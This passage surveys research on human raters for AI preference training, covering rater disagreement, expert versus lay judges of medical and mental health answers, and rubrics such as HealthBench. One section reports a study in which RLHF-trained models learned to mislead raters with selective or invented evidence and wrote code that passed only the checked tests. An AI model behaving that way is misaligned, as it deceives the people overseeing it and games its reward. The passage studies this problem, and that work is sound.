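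Zhang and colleagues examined what MultiPref's raters disagreed about. They called a pair divisive if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs were divisive. Agreement across the whole dataset was low, with a kappa of 0.27, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones.

The researchers then read samples of divisive pairs from MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset and noted the likely causes of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

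| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

MultiPref's raters also disagreed about refusals. Some disagreed about whether the chatbot should have refused, for example when someone asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Others disagreed about which of two refusals was better.

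A degree does not make a rater a better judge of most of these causes. A physicist can say whether an explanation of Schrödinger's cat is correct, but the person who asked can better judge whether it is too technical. This may be why the graduates agreed so little with each other.

The 14% figure for errors probably understates how much correctness mattered. The samples were small, so each share could easily be off by seven points or more. The researchers could also count only the errors they noticed, and because they work on language models, they might have missed a subtle mistake about contract law. If all four raters missed the same mistake, they would have had no reason to disagree, so the pair would not have been in the sample.

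Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on these labels do not reflect the disagreement among raters. The models scored one answer above the other by about as much on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Given one pair of each kind, a standard reward model trained on majority labels identified the divisive one 46% of the time, slightly below chance. The researchers then trained a model to predict both the average score for each answer and the spread of raters' scores. It identified the divisive pair 62% of the time and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard model.

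### Specialist raters for science and code

NVIDIA required stronger qualifications from raters for its next dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters needed a degree in a relevant subject to judge answers about science, technology and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Three to five people compared each pair of answers. NVIDIA encouraged them to search the web but barred them from using AI tools.

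Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for science and 0.90 for code in a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, but they calculated these values after filtering the labels. Raters used a six-point scale, from −3 to 3 with no zero. For each pair, the researchers kept only the three labels closest to one another, then dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points.

This filter would produce high agreement from almost any raters. If three people chose their labels at random, the filter would keep only 28% of their pairs, but the weighted kappa on those pairs would be 0.83. A kappa of about 0.9 is therefore little evidence that the specialists weren't guessing, though they surely weren't. HelpSteer2 shows how much filtering can matter. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.39 using every rater's helpfulness scores, while Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for filtered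 preference labels on the same dataset's answers.

The engineers' labels were also a poor guide to whether code works. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of the dataset, then tested them on the coding part of a benchmark called JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct and one incorrect program. The model trained on the engineers' labels chose the correct program 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on the science graduates' labels and 59.5% for the one trained on general raters' labels. Judging from the scores, the coding part had only about 42 pairs, so these gaps amount to a few pairs.

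The problem is clearer on RM-Bench, a larger benchmark that includes cases where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. On these, the model trained on the engineers' labels was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for science and 67.5% for general questions. When the right answer had the more elaborate style, it scored 94%.

The instructions are the likely cause. NVIDIA asked the engineers to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, as well as whether it was correct. A reward model can learn to recognize good comments more easily than a hidden bug. The three parts of the dataset also used different prompts, so the results don't show that engineers are worse raters than scientists.

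Clearer instructions can improve expert labels a good deal. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, researchers paid specialists in mathematics and 30 other subjects $250 an hour. Three experts judging whether an answer was correct were unanimous only 61% of the time at first. Unanimity rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look for omissions as well as errors and to focus on major ones. Much of the early disagreement must have been about what counts as "correct".

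### Questions that outsiders can't look up

The strongest evidence that expertise matters comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry released in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognized a mistake. Highly skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes on each question, on average, and could search the web freely, but they answered only 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

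GPQA's question writers set out to create a gap between experts and non-experts, so the results show how large that gap can get rather than its usual size. Most paid raters also lack the skills of GPQA's non-experts and don't have half an hour for each question.

Adding more non-experts wouldn't necessarily help. On a question with four options, a crowd's most popular answer can be right even if only 34% choose it, as long as the rest are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. But if 40% of a large crowd chose the same wrong answer, it would beat the right one, and good question writers try to include wrong answers that are this tempting.

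### When training exploits what raters miss

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge how convincing it is, and a model trained on their labels may learn to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The study used a reading task and a programming task because both had answer keys. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

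The researchers compared the raters' accuracy on answers from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Scores from a reward model based on users' general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading | Scores from a reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
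| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Raters' approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the second reading experiment, the raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. They accepted 41% of a set of wrong answers before the model was trained, and 65% of the trained model's wrong answers to the same questions.

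The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some passed every test the students wrote but failed on other inputs. This happened because training reinforced whatever scored well, not because the models planned it. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and the models learned to write programs that passed them.

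The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old. Wen and colleagues didn't compare the students with professional programmers, so the study doesn't show how much greater expertise would have helped. The students' error rate rose by 14 points even though they had relevant training.

### Mistakes in ordinary conversations

Errors that raters miss also turn up in everyday chatbot answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, the dataset behind the sortition panel. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Because 12 is so few, the true error rate for such answers in PRISM could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The rate also applies to chatbots from 2023.

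Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. Two concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the United States. In two conversations, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Yet 49% of PRISM's raters had asked for truthfulness when describing how a chatbot should behave, more than asked for anything else. Raters who value truth can still choose a false answer if they don't recognize the error, and the preference label records that choice.

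One user caught a chatbot inventing facts in a conversation about Italian comics, which the user knew well. A large community sample will include many people with this kind of knowledge, few of whom will have a diploma in it. But their knowledge helps only if they judge answers on subjects they know. This sometimes happens by itself when raters choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM, but it is unlikely when a developer assigns questions at random.

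### What time and tools can do for non-experts

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who study the internet rather than obstetrics or comics, found the errors by spending up to 30 minutes per claim searching for reputable sources. So a careful non-expert can often catch a factual error that the original user missed. At the £9 an hour that PRISM paid its raters, a half-hour check would cost £4.50, which is expensive for routine labels but may be less than an expert would charge.

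The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study also supports giving people more time. The researchers took the correct answers from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, while the raters who made errors had three minutes. Both groups made similar kinds of judgments about the same passages, so much of the raters' error probably came from haste and the model's misleading arguments rather than a lack of credentials. But the study did not test this directly by giving its own raters unlimited time.

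Breaking an answer into steps should help for a similar reason. If a chatbot works out how much paint a room needs, a rater who can't judge the total at a glance can still check the wall area, the coverage printed on the tin and the arithmetic. This works only if the rater can check each step. In many GPQA questions, someone outside the field might not know which steps to check.

AI tools can supply some of the missing knowledge, but they don't reliably make people more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people answered questions with an AI model's help. In one, some participants also saw opposing arguments. In the other, all participants could search the internet freely, and some also got guidance from the model on what to research. Neither addition gave an overall advantage over consulting the model alone. One difficulty was that the model was already highly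 accurate, leaving people little room to improve on it.

Human raters may be more useful on claims where an AI fact-checker is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes one that searches the web and quotes what it finds. Human raters working without its help were significantly more accurate than it was on the claims where it was less confident. A developer could therefore let the AI check the claims it is confident about and spend the money saved on more human time for the rest.

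### Answers that a program can check

For some technical answers, a developer doesn't need raters from either pool, because a program can check the result or test the code. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, describes developers turning to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they want to know which of two explanations is clearer. Wang and colleagues note that developers now use automatic rewards for mathematics, logic and competitive programming, but still need human feedback where a program can't verify the answer.

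Automatic checks are only as good as their tests. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. When training rewarded passing only the two simplest tests, the models learned to pass those without solving many more of the problems. Experts are still needed, but they write thorough tests once instead of judging thousands of answers.

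Computer-checked proofs leave much less room for this kind of failure. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, however persuasive the surrounding text is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a recent example in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently by adding and multiplying. Both proofs come with Lean versions, so nobody has to trust a rater, or even an expert, to confirm the individual steps.

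Specialists still have to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. Students may be better than specialists at rating whether a proof is clear enough to teach from.

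## Medical answers judged by lay readers and by physicians

No program can check most medical advice, so developers need people or other AI models to judge it. Lay readers who rate AI medical answers trust inaccurate ones almost as much as accurate ones. But they can say whether an answer is clear and usable, which physicians can only guess. Physicians also disagree with one another. Developers can make better use of physicians' knowledge by having them write in advance what a good answer should and shouldn't contain.

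### Ten laypeople and five physicians

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots each briefly answer 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on five-point scales without knowing which model had written them.

The ten people who represented "the public" had an average age of about 25. Nine lived in Europe, and all ten had a degree or were studying for one. Most of the physicians were at resident level, and their specialties included general practice, dermatology and radiology.

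| Quality | Who rated it | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability (clear steps to take) | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as favorable to every model, with little separation. This holds for trustworthiness, where the best and worst models were 0.15 points apart, compared with 0.54 for accuracy. But the laypeople saw clear differences in actionability, and they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did, though they reversed that order for ease of understanding.

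Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand (a correlation of −0.37). This may be because thorough answers are harder to read. But with only 30 answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to almost zero, and the other two models showed no such pattern. The researchers calculated 45 correlations between lay and physician scores. Eight were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance, so some are probably real, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

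Groups this small provide little evidence about the public or the medical profession. If five of ten laypeople find an answer confusing, the share of similar people who would find it confusing could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The two groups also answered different questions. Nobody asked the laypeople whether an answer was accurate, so the study doesn't show that they misjudged accuracy.

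### Whether lay readers notice inaccurate answers

A larger study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested this more directly with 300 people recruited online, mostly aged 18 to 49. *NEJM AI* later published it as "People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy".

The researchers collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers and added 30 answers by doctors. They ran three experiments with about 100 people in each, and every participant saw ten questions, each with one answer.

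In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Type of answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
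| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The participants could barely tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. If half of a set of AI answers were accurate, an answer that a participant called valid would have a 52% chance of being accurate. Adding more raters wouldn't help much, because a majority vote would still approve most of the inaccurate answers.

Participants in the remaining experiment read answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. These labels made little difference overall, though people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

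However, "low accuracy" was a broad category that could include an answer with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes". The physicians who voted also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers, which probably made them harsher. Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and these physicians found the two about equally accurate, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable, and the laypeople who accepted them may have been right.

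Physicians can also trust AI too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an AI model's advice. They resisted 92% of incorrect advice when it lacked a supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. The questions where incorrect advice had a supporting citation may have been harder, so the citations may not explain the whole drop. Still, a physician who rates an unfamiliar answer by its references could make the same mistake.

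### Writing the physicians' judgment down first

A developer can ask physicians to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, instead of asking them to rate every answer. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

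Each conversation has its own criteria, worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The score is:

score = total points for the criteria that the answer meets / total positive points available

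Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do after forgetting last night's warfarin, and it answers, "Missing one dose is common, so try not to worry. Take two tablets tonight to catch up. If you notice any bleeding, call your INR clinic." (The INR blood test measures how long blood takes to clot.) A rubric might give 7 points for warning against a double dose, 5 for saying when to take the next dose, and 3 for saying when to seek help, and subtract 8 for recommending a double dose. The answer earns 3 points and loses 8, so it scores −5 out of 15, or −33%.

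A grader using the rubric can check whether the answer recommends a double dose without knowing anything about warfarin. OpenAI uses its own GPT-4.1 as the grader. A careful lay reader could probably apply the rubric too, and a study that gave laypeople and physicians the same rubrics would show how much they narrow the gap between the two groups' judgments.

Physicians still disagree when they use rubrics. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgments, kappa is only a little under 0.4, which is modest for specialists answering yes-or-no questions. HealthBench's own analysis reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians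 and between physicians and GPT-4.1, but it evidently measured agreement differently.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for little of the disagreement. Which physician gave a judgment explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate. Missing information mattered more. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. A developer might therefore get more consistent labels by adding the patient's age and medications to a scenario than by searching for better physicians, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

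Physicians can also agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about drug treatment, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compared 70 answers from physicians with 70 from ChatGPT. They preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Alpha for detecting errors was only 0.49, a disagreement that preference labels alone would not have shown.

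### Errors that physicians had anticipated

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to test Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 of the benchmark's questions to Google and obtained 3,474 usable summaries. They then used GPT-4.1 to grade the summaries against the physicians' rubrics.

Some rubrics included a general check that the answer contained no factual errors, and 93.4% of the 861 summaries with this check passed it. Some rubrics named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the 2,065 summaries with this kind of criterion, 22.2% contained at least one such claim. The rate was 28% among those that had passed the general check.

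The likely reason is that the specific criterion describes the error, whereas the general check requires the grader to notice it unaided. Asking a lay rater "Is this answer accurate?" has the same weakness.

The 22.2% covers only some of the AI Overviews tested. The flagged summaries make up about 13% of all 3,474, though the rest could contain errors that no physician had listed. HealthBench's questions are also longer than typical Google searches, so the rate for ordinary searches could differ. GPT-4.1 made the final judgments, and no physician rechecked the summaries it flagged. On a sample of other answers, it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another, but a small chance of misjudging each claim adds up when a rubric lists several claims to avoid.

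A machine grader can also agree with a clinician for the wrong reason, so *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the specific omissions that AI judges and clinicians cite when they call an answer incomplete. Omissions were the larger problem for Google's summaries, which earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness and 64.7% for communication quality. Physicians wrote the communication criteria too, so that score reflects what physicians think patients find clear.

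### What patients notice

Physicians can be wrong about how an answer comes across. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 text consultations from 17 cancer specialists in China and had GPT-4 write its own replies. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. The patients were unpaid volunteers aged 29 to 63, all in treatment, and two patients rated each reply.

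The table shows how often each group rated a reply's empathy as "great" or "excellent".

| Subject of the consultation | Oncologists rating physicians | Oncologists rating the chatbot | Patients rating physicians | Patients rating the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | 6% | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | 30% | 47% | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic than the physicians, both in consultations about symptoms or tests and in those about treatment. The patients slightly preferred the physicians for symptoms or tests and strongly preferred them for treatment. Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists interpreted the chatbot's long replies, with their lifestyle tips and words of comfort, as empathetic, while patients had trouble finding the information they needed.

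On treatment decisions, patients rated 93% of the physicians' replies as at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of the chatbot's. The oncologists judged 98% of the physicians' replies and 97% of the chatbot's to be fully accurate, so errors clearly don't explain the gap in the patients' trust. Many of the physicians already knew the people they were writing to, which may have made their replies seem more personal.

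Other studies mostly find the opposite on empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of this research, reports that AI replies were rated at least as empathetic as physicians' replies in all but one study, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or other people. Patients therefore don't generally find chatbots cold. But oncologists' ratings were a poor substitute for those of patients deciding on cancer treatment.

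Lay readers can also rate how well they understood an answer. Shekar and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the accurate AI answers. But people can feel they understand an answer and still miss its main point. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. They found that the rest of the answer often "drowned out" the correction, which took up 5% or less of the text in three of the ten. Researchers could test whether lay readers understood the correction by asking them what they would do next and having a physician check their replies.

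Patients can also report how they feel after treatment, and their reports may not match physicians' ratings of their care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

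### Dividing one answer between the pools

The invented warfarin answer is friendly, short and specific, so lay readers might well give it high marks, even though its main instruction is dangerous. Splitting it into parts gives each pool questions that it can answer:

| Part of the answer | Question for physicians or pharmacists | Question for patients |
|---|---|---|
| "Missing one dose is common, so try not to worry." | Is it safe to reassure this patient? | Does this sound kind or dismissive? |
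| "Take two tablets tonight to catch up." | Is the dose right? | Do you know how many tablets to take, and when? |
| "If you notice any bleeding, call your INR clinic." | Is this urgent enough for serious bleeding? | Do you know what to look for and whom to call? |
| Anything left out | Should the chatbot have asked why the patient takes warfarin? | What else would you want to know? |

Averaging patients' and physicians' scores would hide the danger of a clear but unsafe answer. If patients gave it 5 for clarity and physicians gave it 1 for safety, its average of 3 would equal that of a safe but mediocre answer, even though people are more likely to follow a dangerous instruction when it is clear. A developer could instead reject any answer with a serious medical error, then let patients choose among the rest.

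The advice about bleeding is harder to assign to either group. Physicians know which symptoms can signal an emergency, but telling everyone with a minor nosebleed to go to a hospital would worry patients and take up their time and money. Patients would have to make those trips, so it is partly for them to judge how many unnecessary ones are worth making to catch one serious bleed.

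## Mental health answers and psychiatrists who disagree

Physicians often disagree about whether a medical answer meets a written criterion, and psychiatrists rating answers about mental health have disagreed even more. In one study, three psychiatrists practiced together with the same rubric but still scored the same answers very differently. The researchers attributed this to incompatible clinical principles, which they think averaging can't reconcile. They are partly right, but an ambiguous rubric and a narrow range of answers probably lowered the agreement too. Other clinicians have agreed well when rating specific behaviors, even on suicide risk.

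### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answer 90 invented messages from people in distress. The messages covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. Some stated the problem bluntly, while others only hinted at it. In one, a person with a drinking problem writes, "My after-work routine has gotten a bit more... elaborate these days."

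The study had no lay raters. Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, rated the 360 answers without knowing which model had written them. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. They gave each answer eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for harm means the answer was harmless.

The table shows each psychiatrist's average scores and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is higher when the three agree more.

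| Quality | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
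| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |

Every ICC was below 0.40, the minimum under a common guideline. The largest gap between two psychiatrists' averages was 1.69 points, on boundaries, a rating of how clearly an answer explained the chatbot's limits and the need for professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, below the zero expected from chance.

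Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but the differences between topics were modest. Scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Answers about hallucinations caused as much disagreement as those about suicide. With only 36 answers on each topic, the true gap between suicide and ADHD could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26 points, but the psychiatrists clearly didn't agree more on the topics where a bad answer could be fatal.

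### Three clinical outlooks

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour and found three different outlooks.

Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" If an answer avoided harm, A usually scored it well, even if it offered little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C emphasized culture and circumstances. An answer that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot has no information about how isolated its user is or what help is available to them.

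These outlooks help explain the dispute over boundaries. Because a chatbot knows so little about its user, C gave high marks only to answers with an explicit reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional. Few had one, and C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Averaging such views can produce a label that nobody holds. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that everyone would be better off without them, and two psychiatrists score three possible answers. These scores are invented:

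| Answer | Safety-first psychiatrist | Engagement-first psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Responds warmly and asks what happened, but gives no number | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Responds warmly, asks directly about suicide and gives the number | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The cold answer and the warm answer without a number have the same average rating, although each psychiatrist rates one three points higher than the other. A reward model trained on these averages would learn no preference between the two. An irrelevant feature, such as length, could then determine which one the language model writes.

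But the average also puts the combined answer first, and both psychiatrists think that answer is good. Averaging is most misleading when no such answer is available and the developer has thrown away the separate scores. Those scores would show that the psychiatrists disagreed about the answer averaging 3.5, rather than both finding it mediocre, and the developer could then look for a better one.

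### How much of the disagreement is principled

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects principles because it was systematic. Rater A gave a higher score than rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%, which careless scoring would not produce. But the same pattern would appear if the two raters shared principles and C was stricter, just as two teachers can agree on what makes a good essay while one grades more harshly.

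The negative alpha may also reflect strictness. In simplified form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They disagree every time, whereas two scores picked at random from both raters' scores would differ half the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, even though the raters never ranked two answers in opposite orders.

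Jafari and colleagues interpret their negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings agreed a little. The version of the ICC they used also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. By a rough calculation from the published figures, ignoring those differences would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.087 to about 0.3, which is still poor.

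Strictness matters less in ordinary preference training, where raters compare two answers and a harsh rater marks both down. The study collected scores instead of comparisons, but its data are public, so someone could check how often the psychiatrists disagreed on how to rank the four models' answers to the same message.

The rubric probably made the boundaries dispute worse. Its description of a 4 includes a "Clear role statement", while a 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither level. If the rubric had specified whether a chatbot must always identify itself as an AI, much of the largest gap in the study might have disappeared. The psychiatrists would have been applying the same rule, even if they disagreed about whether it was wise.

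The harm scores fit the three outlooks less well. C gave the highest harm scores, and because a 5 on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, C saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues read the scores the other way and write that C saw the answers as more harmful than the other psychiatrists did. B, who focused on engagement, saw more harm than A, who put safety first. C may have thought that most answers were safe but inadequate, which would also be a coherent outlook. But if a coherent outlook can explain either reading of the scores, the interviews are weak evidence that the outlooks caused the scores. Each outlook also belongs to only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate its effect from that person's rating habits.

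The low ICCs may partly reflect how similar the answers were. Suppose raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of one point, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.49), or 0.67. If the answers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the ICC drops to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.49), or 0.25, even though the raters' errors are the same size. All 360 answers came from capable chatbots, and most of the average scores were above 3.5. Adding some deliberately bad answers would have shown whether the psychiatrists at least agreed on those.

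Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. B's view depends on the prediction that cold answers drive people away, which researchers could test by counting how many users seek help after each kind of answer. Clinical experience hasn't settled such questions. In the interview, A said psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy. Even with good evidence, someone would have to decide how many users a chatbot may put off with crisis messages to reach one more person in danger. That decision is partly for patients to make, as with the advice to the warfarin patient about bleeding.

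### Rating specific behaviors

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk when the rubric is more specific. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested this with six licensed clinicians employed by Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the rubric. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety by filling in a 30-item form about particular behaviors, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined whether each aspect was classed as best practice, suboptimal, potentially harmful or not relevant.

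All three clinicians gave the same rating 75% of the time, and alpha was 0.77. The rubric classed a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, so the clinicians didn't have to decide the question that divided A and C. The conversations also varied more in quality than the answers in Jafari and colleagues' study, which made the differences clearer and easier to agree on. Clinicians rated 31% of the aspects as best practice and 24% as potentially harmful.

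These clinicians were colleagues who had trained together, and they received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration can produce conformity instead of independent judgment. In Coyne's terms, the Spring Health clinicians were mainly extending the judgment of the people who wrote the rubric. Their agreement is evidence that they could apply its rules, but not that the rules protect anyone. Even with shared training and feedback, the most common split when two clinicians disagreed, at 27.5%, was between "best practice" and "potentially harmful."

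Another panel had a conflict much like the one between A and B. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinicians to help calibrate a test of how chatbots talk with teenagers. Three clinicians judged each of 30 simulated conversations against a list of safety criteria. Alpha was 0.55 across two rounds of calibration. The clinicians had trouble agreeing on when a chatbot should ask about possible risks and when asking might introduce worries that the teenager hadn't raised. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the clinicians' values and assumptions, but they cite Jafari and colleagues for this and didn't test it themselves. Still, the dispute over asking about risk suggests that some of the disagreement was principled.

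### What a larger panel would fix

The level of disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists wasn't unusual. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 488 ratings of how concerning individual chatbot replies were from 27 clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. The ICC for a single rater was 0.31, about the same as the best result in the psychiatrists' study.

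An average over more raters is more reliable. If r is the ICC for one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

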